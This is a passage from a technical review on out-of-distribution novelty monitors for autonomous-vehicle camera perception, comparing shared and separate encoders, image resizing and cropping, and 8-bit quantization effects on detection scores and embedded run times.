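How well a monitor detects novelty depends partly on which encoder layer its features come from. Inside each transformer block, an attention layer combines information from different patches. DOoD uses this layer's "keys", which are vectors that help determine which patches are combined. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), which measured novelty as distance from stored training features, found that features from inside the attention layers outperformed block outputs by about 20% with one type of transformer and 55% with another. An engineer may therefore have to recompile the perception network to output features from an internal layer that it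 would normally discard.

DOoD uses an MLP denoiser that processes each feature separately, because a U-Net can use the strong correlations between neighbouring features to fill in an unknown object. Galesso and colleagues found that the U-Net's novelty scores could be correct around the edge of such an object but too low inside it. On RoadAnomaly, the MLP had an average precision of 84.7%, compared with 67.3% for the U-Net. The gap was smaller on the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound, which has small obstacles, where the MLP scored 31.5% and the U-Net 25.9%.

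The shared encoder also limits the head's performance. With features from two segmentation networks, Segmenter-B and SETR-L, DOoD's AP was almost the same on RoadAnomaly (89.1% and 88.6%), but on the small obstacles it was 43.0% with Segmenter-B and 64.4% with SETR-L. A team that chooses its segmentation network for other reasons could lose 21 points on small obstacles without noticing.

### PixOOD on an embedded module

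PixOOD does not generate anything, but it is a useful comparison because de Martino and colleagues timed it on a Jetson AGX Orin. It works in four steps:

1. DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer, divides the image into 14×14-pixel patches and computes a feature for each.
2. For each of 19 known classes, a small MLP gives the patch a class score, and a search finds its distance to the nearest of 1,000 typical features from the training data.
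3. A scoring step compares these two numbers with their distribution over ordinary patches of that class. The result, $F_c$, is near 1 for a typical patch and near 0 for an unusual one.
4. The novelty score is $1-\max_c F_c$, which is high only if the patch fits none of the classes.

The original program ran the third step on the CPU, using 64-bit arithmetic and handling one class at a time. It had to copy the data for each frame from the GPU to main memory and back. Moving this step to the GPU cut the time from 234.7 to 62.1 ms and changed AP by less than 0.15%.

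De Martino and colleagues then compiled the pipeline with TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for optimising a trained network for a particular GPU. The export format did not support the search function in the scoring step, so they replaced it with a precomputed 200×200 table for each class. Compilation, smaller images and 16-bit arithmetic together cut the time to 13.3 ms per frame, or 75 frames per second. The pipeline used 0.44 J per frame, which is 11 W at 25 frames per second.

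These times include running PixOOD's encoder, a DINOv2 network that only the monitor uses. The encoder is frozen, meaning that its weights never change after pretraining. If perception used the same frozen DINOv2, the monitor could reuse its output and skip the encoding step. De Martino and colleagues don't time the steps separately, but counting multiplications gives a rough estimate of the savings. The search takes about 7 million multiplications per patch and the encoder about 30 million, so without the encoder the monitor might need about a fifth of the time, or 2.5 to 3 ms per image. Six cameras would then need 15 to 18 ms instead of 80, which fits within the 20 ms available at 25 frames per second.

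Few perception networks would provide exactly these features, though. With a different encoder, the engineer would have to retrain the MLP and recompute the typical features and the score distributions. Detection might also get worse, because PixOOD relies on DINOv2's broad pretraining.

### Scoring the whole frame

PixOOD's AP of 87.46% on LostAndFound covers only the road and pavement, because the standard test ignores all other pixels. When de Martino and colleagues scored the whole frame, AP fell to 0.20%. The AP of a version built on the newer DINOv3 fell from 78.86% to 0.31%.

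The added ordinary pixels alone would lower AP, but FPR95 also rose, from 1.81% to 70.49%, so the detector does give high scores to much of the scenery. Vojir and colleagues also evaluated only the road, so JSRNet's original results don't show how it scores the scenery either.

In a shared design, the segmentation network already marks the road, so the monitor can ignore alarms elsewhere. However, if the network labels a fallen tree across the lane as vegetation, this mask would exclude the tree and suppress the monitor's alarm. Treating everything inside the road's outline as road would prevent some of these missed alarms.

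### When perception and the monitor fail together

A separate monitor is valuable because it can catch what perception misses. The chance that both miss a hazard is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{perception misses}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{perception misses})$$

If perception misses 1% of hazards, the monitor misses 10%, and their misses are independent, 0.1% of hazards get past both. If the monitor instead misses half of the hazards that perception misses, 0.5% get past both, five times as many, although testing each one separately would show the same miss rates as before.

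Sharing features makes the perception network and the monitor more likely to fail together. If an encoder produces nearly the same features for a bare road and for a road with a dark plank on it, no score based on those features can separate the two. Segmentation training does little to preserve the difference, because the correct label for the surrounding road is the same in both images.

The three generative designs differ in how far this affects them:

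| Monitor | Perception task | Encoder training | Score based on | Operations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE by Amini and colleagues | Steering | Together with the decoder | Pixels | About 1 billion at 200×66 |
| JSRNet | Segmentation | Fixed beforehand | Pixels and class scores | About 0.1 trillion at 2048×1024 |
| DOoD | Segmentation | Fixed beforehand | Features and class scores | About 0.1 trillion per noise level at 1280×720 |

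DOoD uses only the segmentation network's outputs and features, so it has no safeguard when those features leave out an object. A monitor that rebuilds the image can compare its reconstruction with the original frame. If the features leave out a plank on the road, the decoder produces bare road and the plank appears as an error. This is a good argument for rebuilding pixels despite the extra computation, although none of the three papers tests it directly.

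*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* makes a general case for a separate encoder, noting that a detector built on a network's internal layers is tightly coupled to that network's performance. The paper's risk model assumes that the monitor and the object detector give independent results whenever both meet their deadlines, and justifies this by training the monitor separately. An engineer who shares an encoder can't use that assumption. Sharing also links the two programs' deadlines, because any delay in perception's encoder delays the monitor.

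Proponents of reuse usually reply that a separate encoder isn't fully independent either. The same paper describes a separately trained VAE as only conditionally independent, given the shared training set. For example, if debris often appears in the background of the training images, both networks may learn to treat it as ordinary. Both also receive the same camera image, so a dirty lens affects both.

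Even separate networks may start from the same weights. *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation* (2018) used separate networks for out-of-distribution detection and segmentation, but both began with weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Only the detector's last layers were then trained further.

A separate encoder is still useful even when it is only partly independent of the perception network's. Two encoders trained on the same images for different tasks can discard different details. A monitor whose encoder learned from different images would be more independent.

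### Small objects on a coarse feature map

Perception encoders reduce the resolution of the image, and a shared head has to work at that reduced resolution. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. A box 30 cm high at 60 m, the distance in the stopping example, is then 10 pixels high in the image. That is shorter than one of DOoD's 16×16 patches, so most of the patch containing the box is road.

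Even small differences in patch size may matter. De Martino and colleagues think DINOv3's larger patches, 16 pixels wide instead of 14, probably explain why its AP on LostAndFound was 8.6 points lower. The two encoders also differ in other ways, so patch size may not fully explain the gap.

A head can recover some detail by also taking features from earlier layers, which have higher resolution. *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues, 2019) describes a shared network that does this, enlarging the coarse features in three stages and blending in finer ones at each stage. The extra layers are worth the computation if segmentation needs them too.

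### Retraining perception

When a team retrains its perception network, the features change, and a head trained on the old ones may no longer work. Retraining the head can be quick; DOoD's denoiser took about five hours on one RTX 3090. Testing the new monitor takes longer, and it is still necessary even if the retrained network has good segmentation results.

Vojir and colleagues trained two versions of the same ResNet-101 segmentation network and fitted JSRNet to each. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how well predicted regions overlap with the true ones. The other columns give AP:

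| Version | Segmentation mIoU | LostAndFound | Road Anomaly | Road Obstacles | Fishyscapes | Average AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51.6% | 79.4% | 92.7% | 73.9% | 85.5% | 82.9% |
| Second | 66.1% | 78.0% | 94.4% | 84.0% | 78.3% | 83.7% |

AP rose by 10 points on one data set and fell by 7 on another, though the average barely changed.

More training can improve perception while making the monitor worse, so the best version of the network for perception may not be the best for the monitor. *Far Away in the Deep Space* reports that novelty detection performance varied greatly during training, tended to peak before segmentation had fully converged, and then declined as the network became overconfident.

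One alternative is to train the encoder for both segmentation and novelty detection. Bevandić and colleagues added a second head that classifies each pixel as known or unknown, using pasted ImageNet objects as examples of the unknown. AP for detecting animals pasted into street scenes rose from 6.0% to 46.8%, while segmentation mIoU fell from 49.1% to 47.4%. Of the six encoders they tried, the best at segmentation was the worst at detecting the animals. *Fool Me Once* (2021) first trains the encoder for both tasks, then adds a separate decoder for novelty. With either method, every update to the perception network has to take the monitor's requirements into account.

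Freezing the encoder permanently would avoid the problem, because each team could then retrain its own heads without changing the features the other depends on. The perception network may lose some accuracy, since nobody would have tuned those features for its task.

### Shared and separate encoders compared

The closest thing to a direct comparison is in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. It tests whole-frame detectors that use a ResNet-50 segmentation network trained on Cityscapes against detectors with a separate encoder. The separate detectors model their features with a normalizing flow. These are AUROCs:

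| Encoder and score | LostAndFound | Generated objects | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ResNet-50, nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Shared ResNet-50, gradients (GradNorm) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Separate ResNet-50 from ImageNet, flow | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Separate ResNet-50 from CLIP, flow | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Separate Swin-B from Grounding DINO, flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

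Separate encoders were far better than both shared detectors at detecting objects that an image generator had added to street scenes, a task on which the shared detectors did no better than guessing. For fog and rain, GradNorm on the shared network beat both separate encoders of the same size. Only Swin-B, a larger transformer, beat GradNorm in all four columns.

The comparison changes both the encoder and the scoring method, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from sharing the encoder. A flow fitted to the segmentation network's own features might have closed some of the gap. The separate encoders also had much broader pretraining, which probably helped them more than being separate did. Another practical reason for a separate encoder, according to the paper, is that a supplier's perception network may not give access to its internal layers.

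Such tests can miss one advantage of shared features, which is that they reflect the perception network's own condition. In *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, a master's thesis supervised at Volvo Cars, Chen and Wang (2025) measured how far the hidden features of a YOLOv5 object detector lay from those of its training images. In their tests, which used only the CARLA simulator, the detector tended to perform worse as this distance grew.

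An engineer can decide whether to reuse the perception encoder on a particular vehicle by fitting the same head to its features and to those of a small separate encoder, then testing both on the frames where perception failed. If the head on the shared encoder catches nearly as many of those failures, the processor time a second encoder would need is better used elsewhere.

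## Shrinking the input image

A monitor with its own encoder can work on a smaller copy of the frame, while one that reuses the perception network's encoder must use the same image size as that network. Shrinking the frame saves a lot of arithmetic and needs no new hardware, but a distant obstacle may end up smaller than a pixel.

### How running time depends on image size

A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in the image. With $K \times K$ filters, $C_{\text{in}}$ input channels, $C_{\text{out}}$ output channels and an output of $W \times H$ positions, it needs $K^2 C_{\text{in}} C_{\text{out}} W H$ multiplications. Scaling both sides of the image by a factor $\rho$ therefore scales the number of multiplications by $\rho^2$, so halving the width and height reduces it to a quarter. *MobileNets* (2017) uses this relation to trade accuracy for speed in small image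 classifiers.

Transformers can save more. For an image of $N$ fixed-size patches, each described by $d$ numbers, one layer needs about

$$12Nd^2 + 2N^2d$$

multiplications. The first term comes from layers that process each patch separately, and the second from attention, which compares every patch with every other. Since $N$ shrinks with $\rho^2$, the attention term shrinks with $\rho^4$. *Swin Transformer* (2021) describes a design that compares patches only within small windows, so its arithmetic grows in proportion to $N$.

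The accelerated PixOOD uses a small DINOv2 encoder with embedding dimension $d$ = 384. A railway image 640 pixels wide is split into about 1,300 patches, and one 1,792 pixels wide into about 10,600. The larger image has eight times as many pixels but requires 29 times as much arithmetic in the encoder, and attention's share of that arithmetic rises from about a third to about four fifths.

Measured times usually fall more slowly than the arithmetic, because part of the time is fixed. For a convolutional network, a reasonable model is

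$$t(\rho) = t_0 + \rho^2 t_1$$

where $t_0$ covers work such as starting each operation on the GPU. Nishikawa (2026), in *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification*, timed six image classifiers on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded module. Going from 224×224 to 16×16 pixels cut the pixel count by a factor of 196 but the GPU time by only 1.5 to 2.7. A smaller image was sometimes slower. One large DINOv2 network took 11.7 ms at 140×140 pixels and 16.8 ms at 126×126.

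The fixed part of the processing time matters less with larger images. *Real-Time Foreign Object Recognition Based on Improved Wavelet Scattering Deep Network* (2025) reports speeds on an Orange Pi 5B, a hobby board, that correspond to 4.3 ms for a 540p image and 14.9 ms for a 1080p one, or 3.5 times as long for four times the pixels.

Whether a monitor fits its time budget can depend on how much of its run time stays fixed when the image shrinks. With six cameras at 30 frames per second, the hypothetical 12 ms monitor has 2.2 ms per image. If all 12 ms scaled with pixel count, shrinking each side of the image to 43% of its original length would be enough. If 2 ms were fixed, each side would have to shrink to about a seventh.

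Preprocessing can also distort tests of how image size affects speed. Nishikawa found that shrinking the input from 224×224 to 80×80 pixels cut one classifier's total time by 13.5% when the program decoded every image from a file, and by 46% when the frame was already in memory, as it is in a car.

A published frame rate may be listed with the original image size even if the network processed a smaller copy. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* reports 42.7 frames per second on an A40, a data-centre GPU, for 2048×1024 images and a transformer with 8×8-pixel patches. At full size, each image would have 32,768 patches, and attention alone would need about 40 trillion operations. Even at its 16-bit peak, the A40 could then process at most about four frames per second. The network almost certainly received much smaller images, so the reported rate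 does not show how fast it would run at full resolution.

### How many pixels an obstacle covers

In a pinhole camera, which is a good approximation for most forward-facing cameras, an object of height $S$ at distance $D$ has an image height of

$$h = \frac{fS}{D}, \qquad f = \frac{W/2}{\tan(\theta/2)}$$

where $W$ is the image width in pixels, $\theta$ the horizontal field of view and $f$ the focal length in pixels. A 1920-pixel image with a 60° view has a focal length of 1,663 pixels. A box 0.3 m high at 50 m is then 10 pixels high.

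The table shows what remains after resizing. It also gives the distance at which the box reaches 10 pixels, and the highest speed from which a car could stop within that distance on a dry road, braking at 8 m/s² after a total delay of 0.3 s. The 10-pixel requirement is only an example, since detectors differ:

| Image width | Box height at 50 m | Box is 10 pixels high at | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
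| 1920 | 10 pixels | 50 m | 93 km/h |
| 640 | 3.3 pixels | 17 m | 51 km/h |
| 224 | 1.2 pixels | 5.8 m | 27 km/h |
| 160 | 0.8 pixels | 4.2 m | 22 km/h |

A monitor on the 640-pixel image could be nine times faster and still be unsuitable for a country road, because a few milliseconds saved can't make up for 33 m of lost range. (The table assumes that resizing keeps the image's shape. Squeezing a 1920×1080 frame into a 224×224 square would leave the box 1.2 pixels wide and 2.1 high.)

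Resizing also lowers contrast if the method averages neighbouring pixels. At an image width of 160 pixels, a square box covers at most 69% of one pixel. If the box lies where four pixels meet, it covers about 17% of each, and the rest of each pixel is road.

Small obstacles are hard to detect even before the image is shrunk. Chan and colleagues found that detectors were most likely to miss the smallest obstacles completely, marking none of their pixels. The smallest obstacles in RoadObstacle21 cover 18 pixels, and shrinking the image to a third of its original width and height would leave only two.

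### A search over image sizes

Yuhas and colleagues tested how far they could shrink the input image on their robot cars in Duckietown, a model town for driving experiments. They recorded four runs along an 8-metre indoor track with each of five backgrounds, then added rain or snow digitally and changed the brightness.

A genetic algorithm chose the preprocessing for the β-VAE detector. It tests a few combinations of settings, mixes the best ones, makes random changes and repeats. The settings were the image size, colour or greyscale, and the interpolation method, which determines how each new pixel is computed. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies one original pixel, while bilinear and bicubic interpolation blend several. Each combination's fitness was the harmonic mean of its AUROCs for rain and brightness, which penalises a detector that handles only one of them.

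Three separate searches covered small, medium and large images, so that large images could not displace the small ones, which are faster to process. Each search ran for 16 generations of five candidates.

The optical-flow detector went through a similar search of 100 generations. Here the settings were the image size, the interpolation method and the number of consecutive flow fields, from two to six. The fitness combined the AUROCs for rain and snow. Area interpolation, an extra option in this search, averages all the original pixels that fall within each new one. All these results are for 32-bit arithmetic:

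| Detector | Sizes searched | Best size | Interpolation | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 3–76 pixels wide | 29×29, grey | Bilinear | 0.802 |
| β-VAE | 77–150 | 86×86, grey | Nearest neighbour | 0.813 |
| β-VAE | 151–224 | 212×212, grey | Nearest neighbour | 0.837 |
| β-VAE, original | – | 224×224, colour | Bilinear | 0.831 |
| Optical flow | 32×24, 64×48 | 64×48 | Area | 0.942 |
| Optical flow | 96×72, 128×96 | 128×96 | Area | 0.997 |
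| Optical flow | 160×120, 200×150 | 160×120 | Area | 0.998 |
| Optical flow, original | – | 160×120 | Bilinear | 0.997 |

The 29 × 29 pixel greyscale image contains 841 numbers, compared with 150,528 in the original, yet fitness fell by only 0.029. Yuhas and colleagues report a 37.5% shorter response time for a 3.5% loss of AUROC, which matches the results for this detector. The time saving is small for an input with 179 times fewer numbers, probably because of fixed overheads.

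The 212-pixel design's lead over the original may be due to chance. It was the best of up to 80 candidates, while the original was a single design, and AUROC varied noticeably even between images of similar size. The switch to greyscale is more convincing because all three searches selected it.

All three winning flow detectors used six flow fields, the maximum. Shrinking the images to 128×96 left fitness unchanged, but the 32-bit version ran 2% slower than the original on the Jetson Nano, perhaps because area interpolation takes longer. The paper's main reported saving for this detector, 51.2% with a 0.7% loss of AUROC, matches the result for a version that also used 8-bit numbers.

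The fitness values don't show that optical flow is better than the β-VAE, because the two searches used different tests. The flow detector had to flag rain of a strength that the β-VAE's training data included as normal. A 29-pixel monitor may be good enough to detect unusual weather and lighting on a model track, but neither test contained unfamiliar objects, so the results don't show whether it would detect a box in the road.

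### Darkness, rain and small objects

One candidate in the β-VAE search used 26×26-pixel colour images. Its AUROC was 0.823 for brightness and 0.5 for rain, the same as guessing. These results fit how resizing affects an image, since averaging pixels preserves overall brightness but blends thin bright streaks into the background.

Rain can still be detectable at this size. The 29-pixel winner reached a harmonic mean of 0.802, which requires both of its AUROCs to be at least 0.67. Heavy rain also makes the whole image slightly paler, which some detectors may pick up. Feng and colleagues suspect their reconstruction detector handled added rain better on nuScenes than on Synthia because white rain contrasts more with darker images. The average intensity is 95 out of 256 in nuScenes and 117 in Synthia.

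Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2021), in *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards*, compared whole-frame changes directly with small objects. They trained autoencoders for indoor drones and a ground robot whose cameras gave 512×512 images. The autoencoder always took a 64×64 input. It received either the whole frame shrunk to that size or random patches from a larger version of the frame, with the patch scores averaged. These are AUROCs:

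| Frame size before scoring | Mist | Camera defects | Puddles | Tape across the path | Screws on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64, whole frame | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 128×128, patches | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 256×256, patches | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 512×512, patches | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Shrinking the whole frame worked well for detecting mist and camera defects but no better than guessing for tape and screws. An engineer can reasonably expect similar results in a car, with darkness, fog and a faulty camera still detectable after heavy shrinking, but not small objects or most rain streaks.

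The table also shows that full resolution alone doesn't solve the problem. A close-up patch of mist has little detail, so the autoencoder rebuilds it easily and gives it a lower score than an ordinary patch. Screws remained hard to detect at every size, probably in part because averaging over patches dilutes the scores of the few that contain them. A 512×512 frame also takes 64 patches, each requiring a pass through the network.

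In a test flight, a drone running the whole-frame version did detect the tape. A car at 100 km/h can't wait, as a slow drone can, until a small object fills more of the image.

### PixOOD at three resolutions

The most useful measurements for per-pixel detection come from de Martino and colleagues, who tested PixOOD on 1,800 railway images with artificial obstacles. The originals were 2464×1600 pixels. Any detector, generative or not, loses the same pixels when the image shrinks. The times are for a Jetson AGX Orin, with DINOv2 in 16-bit and DINOv3 in 32-bit arithmetic:

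| Longer side | DINOv2: AP | FPR95 | Time | DINOv3: AP | FPR95 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1792 pixels | 43.6% | 30.1% | – | 56.8% | 29.8% | – |
| 896 pixels | 46.8% | 31.6% | 28.2 ms | 24.9% | 45.6% | 50.9 ms |
| 640 pixels | 39.5% | 37.4% | 13.3 ms | 10.6% | 56.4% | 21.7 ms |

Only DINOv2 at 640 pixels fits the 20 ms budget of the single-camera example, and its AP is 7 points lower than at 896 pixels. DINOv3 is the best encoder at 1792 pixels but by far the worst at 640, so full-resolution rankings are a poor basis for choosing an encoder for small inputs.

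De Martino and colleagues again point to DINOv3's larger patches, but patch size can only partly explain why DINOv3 is more sensitive to shrinking. At 896 pixels, DINOv3 divides the image into about 2,000 patches and reaches an AP of 24.9%, while DINOv2 reaches 39.5% at 640 pixels with only about 1,300 patches.

DINOv2's AP was highest at the middle size, although its FPR95 was slightly better at 1792 pixels. *RADIOlogy* (2026) describes a similar pattern in factory inspection, where a detector's AUROC for whole images rose from 89.6% at 224 pixels to 93.0% at 512 and then levelled off, while its ability to locate defects peaked at 448. The paper suggests that each patch of a larger image covers a smaller region and so contains less information. Datasets with the finest details still benefited from more pixels. An engineer should therefore test several sizes before choosing the largest one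 that fits the deadline.

### Cropping to the road

Cropping reduces the pixel count without shrinking distant objects. A 640×360 window cut from the middle of a 1920×1080 frame takes as much computation as the whole frame resized to 640×360, but the box at 50 m keeps its 10 pixels instead of shrinking to 3.3. *VL4AD* (2024) reports that distant obstacles barely stood out from the road when its detector processed the whole frame, but stood out clearly when it processed only the area around them. That test cropped the frame using the obstacles' known positions, which a car doesn't have.

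With the same 60° camera, the window covers only 22° from side to side, so much of the scene goes unmonitored. At 50 m it is 19 m wide, enough for most roads, but at 15 m it is less than 6 m wide, so a child about to step off the pavement may be outside it. If the camera is 1.5 m above a level road and the window is centred on the horizon, the window excludes the road surface closer than 14 m. On a bend with a radius below about 130 m, the lane 50 m ahead falls outside the window. A fixed window also misses low branches and hanging cables near the car.

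Cropping the monitor's input is easier to justify if the monitored network receives only the same crop. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), for example, the driving networks received images cropped to 200×66 pixels. Nothing outside the crop could affect their steering, so a monitor that only has to predict their errors can use the same crop. Detecting hazards outside the crop requires a wider view.

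Uneven resizing is a compromise that shrinks some parts of the frame more than others. *FOVEA* (2021) enlarges the areas where small objects are likely, such as near the horizon, and compresses the rest while keeping objects at the edges in view. It more than doubled an object detector's average precision for small objects on two driving data sets. *LiDAR Cluster First and Camera Inference Later* (2021) proposes using distances from a laser scanner to shrink near objects more than far ones. Neither method was designed for novelty detection. A generative monitor would need training on images distorted in the same way, or it might flag the distortion as novel.

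A monitor could also combine a full-resolution crop for detecting obstacles with a small copy of the whole frame for detecting weather, darkness and camera faults. Adding a 224×126 copy to the 640×360 crop increases the pixel count by 12%, but the fixed overhead of running a second network could increase the processing time by more than that.

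## Quantizing, pruning and compiling the monitor

Shrinking the image reduces the arithmetic, but an engineer can also keep the image size and reduce the computing power the network needs. Quantization replaces 32-bit floating-point numbers with numbers that use fewer bits, pruning sets unimportant weights to zero, and distillation trains a small network to imitate a larger one. A compiler then turns the result into a program for a specific chip. Any of these steps can change the novelty score, and some conversions fail without an error message.

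### How 8-bit quantization works

An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so the conversion has to spread them over the range of numbers that a layer produces. It turns a real number $x$ into an integer $q$, and back into an approximation $\hat{x}$, as follows:

$$q = \text{clip}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right)+z,\ -128,\ 127\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = s\,(q-z)$$

The scale $s$ is the step between neighbouring values, and the zero point $z$ is the integer that stands for 0. In the optical-flow detector by Feng and colleagues, the encoder for vertical motion has a scale of 0.01613845 and a zero point of 13. An output of 0.7 is 43.37 steps, which rounds to 43, and adding the zero point gives a stored integer of 56. Converting it back gives 0.694. For values within the range the integers can represent, the rounding error is at most half a step, or about 0.008.

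With these settings, the integers cover only the range from −2.28 to 1.84. If the encoder produces a mean of 3, the conversion clips it to 1.84, so the square used in the novelty score falls from 9 to 3.4.

Clipping is a risk for a novelty monitor because novel images are more likely to produce values outside the quantization range, so clipping may lower scores that should be high. The range is usually set by running the network on a calibration set of sample inputs. Feng and colleagues used their training images, which are all ordinary. *Coverage-Based Calibration for Post-Training Quantization*, a 2026 paper on choosing calibration samples, notes that samples from a narrow domain may never trigger some of a network's extreme values. More varied samples would widen the range, but a wider range would also make each quantization step larger.

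Weights are easier to convert because they don't depend on the input. According to *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026), NVIDIA's compiler TensorRT sets the scale for each output channel to the channel's largest absolute weight divided by 127, and sets the zero point to 0.

### Why rounding affects a score more than a label

An image classifier picks the class with the highest output, so rounding changes the label only when it changes which output is highest. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that 8-bit conversion changed a small classifier's label on 27 of 1,000 images. The classifier's average confidence on those images was 0.42, compared with 0.83 overall, so most of the labels that changed were already uncertain.

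A novelty monitor compares the score itself with a threshold. Suppose ordinary scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 0.1% of ordinary frames, or 108 false alarms an hour at 30 frames per second. If conversion raises every score by half a standard deviation, the same threshold gives about 520 false alarms an hour. If conversion lowers every score by the same amount, the threshold gives about 18, but the monitor misses more novel frames. AUROC stays the same in both cases because the ranking of the frames doesn't change.

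The engineer therefore has to set a new threshold from the converted monitor's own scores on ordinary images, but even that may not restore the old behaviour. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *EdgeZSAD* with a non-generative detector for factory defects. They set each version's threshold by the same rule on 608 ordinary images, and every version flagged 30 of them. On a different data set, the version with 8-bit weights missed 21.3% of defects and gave false alarms on 7.6% of ordinary images, compared with 20.3% and 10.1% for the 16-bit version, although their AUROCs differed by only 0.4 points.

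Coarse scores can also produce ties, where many frames get exactly the same value. If 2% of ordinary frames share the highest score, no threshold can give a false alarm rate between 0 and 2%. Ge, Addepalli and colleagues (2026), in *Classical Hardware Acceleration of Quantum Autoencoders for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*, saw such ties when they reduced the precision of a detector for particle collisions. AUROC hardly changed and sometimes rose, but the detection rate at their very strict threshold changed substantially. They concluded that the detection rate at the working threshold is the better test of a low-precision detector.

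### 8-bit timings on a Raspberry Pi

Feng and colleagues converted three trained detectors to 8 bits and ran them on a Raspberry Pi 3B+ with an Edge TPU. The 32-bit versions ran on the Pi's own CPU, so the comparison changes both the precision and the processor. Times are in milliseconds:

| Detector | 32-bit network | 32-bit total | 8-bit network | 8-bit total | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
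| Latent | 220.6 | 230.5 | 10.7 | 20.6 | 14.3 → 3.7 MB |
| Optical flow | 117.7 | 149.4 | 26.6 | 58.3 | 8.7 → 2.4 MB |
| Reconstruction | 336.6 | 346.5 | 482.1 | 492.0 | 101.0 → 25.5 MB |

The latent detector became 11 times faster and now fits within a 33 ms frame period, provided the Pi runs nothing else. Resizing the image takes almost half of the remaining time. The flow detector gained less because computing the optical flow still takes 31.7 ms on the CPU, more than half of the detector's total time.

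The reconstruction detector became 42% slower. Most of its decoder could not run on the Edge TPU, and Feng and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the time needed to send intermediate results back to the Pi over USB 2.0. The network's size probably contributed too. At 25.5 MB, it is about three times as large as the Edge TPU's on-chip memory, so some weights may have to cross the USB link again for every frame. Each megabyte takes about 17 ms at the link's peak rate of 60 MB/s.

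All three detectors performed slightly worse. Feng and colleagues plot the F1 scores without listing them, but they say the flow detector lost more than image classifiers usually do. They cite Inception v4, whose accuracy falls from 80.1% to 79.5% at 8 bits. They suspect that the flow detector loses precision when its integer outputs are converted back to real numbers to compute the score.

### Choosing precision and image size together

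Yuhas and colleagues tested the best designs from their image-size search at three precisions. These are the harmonic means of the AUROCs for two kinds of novelty:

| Detector | Image size | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 29×29 | 0.802 | 0.812 | 0.817 |
| β-VAE | 86×86 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| β-VAE | 212×212 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| β-VAE, original | 224×224 | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.836 |
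| Optical flow | 64×48 | 0.942 | 0.929 | 0.904 |
| Optical flow | 128×96 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Optical flow | 160×120 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.982 |
| Optical flow, original | 160×120 | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.979 |

The two small β-VAEs improved slightly at 8 bits. Yuhas and colleagues suggest that lower precision may help the network generalise. They recomputed the detector's reference scores on ordinary images for the 8-bit version but not for the 16-bit one, which may account for part of the gain. The differences are small enough that they could also be due to chance.

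All the flow detectors got worse at 8 bits. The 160×120 design's score fell from 0.998 to 0.982, which means the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from roughly 0.2% to 1.8%. The 128×96 design was the best of the four at 8 bits but not at 32 bits, so an engineer should compare image sizes after conversion.

Lower precision didn't reliably save time either. Half precision (16-bit) usually slowed the β-VAE down on the Jetson Nano's GPU. For small images, running the 8-bit version on the Nano's CPU was faster than using the GPU, but for larger images it wasn't. The same can happen on more powerful modules. *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization* (2026) timed the image encoders of five vision-language models on Jetson NX and AGX modules, and all of them took longer at 8 bits, by a factor of 1.15 to 4.66. One encoder went from 98.5 to 459.1 ms on the AGX. A likely reason is that the software spent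 more time converting numbers than it saved on arithmetic.

Recent 8-bit results for other generative detectors come mainly from outside driving. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026) describes autoencoders and a VAE for heart signals on a Raspberry Pi 4. Converting them to 8 bits made them 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast and changed the AUROC of the convolutional models by less than 0.12%. Ge and colleagues needed more precision for their collision detector, a VAE whose first layer simulates a quantum circuit. When they varied the precision of all its numbers together, detection collapsed at 14 bits or fewer.

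Tests on ordinary images can miss the accuracy a model loses when it is quantized to 4 bits. *Recti-Q* (2026) found that image classifiers with 4-bit weights kept nearly all their accuracy on ordinary test images, but one lost more than 4 points on sketches, which were unlike its training data. A novelty monitor has to work on unfamiliar inputs, so its tests need to include them.

### Replacing an unsupported activation function

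Yuhas and colleagues replaced leaky ReLU with plain ReLU in their β-VAE for the Edge TPU. The encoder could then no longer output a negative log-variance, so no latent variable could have a variance below 1. A latent variable needs a small variance to carry precise information about the image. With plain ReLU, the latent variables no longer separated rain from brightness, which the detector needs them to do.

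Yuhas and colleagues retrained the encoder in two ways, once to output the negative logarithm of the variance and once to output the variance itself. The second version separated the factors best, even compared with the original network with leaky ReLU.

This repair may make small variances more sensitive to rounding. With the scale from the earlier example, a variance of 0.01 rounds up to 0.016, which lowers that variable's KL term by about 0.24. A variance of 0.005 rounds to zero, so the KL term contains the logarithm of zero. The scoring code needs a minimum variance to prevent this. The Wasserstein score that Feng and colleagues used for optical flow avoids the problem because it has no logarithm.

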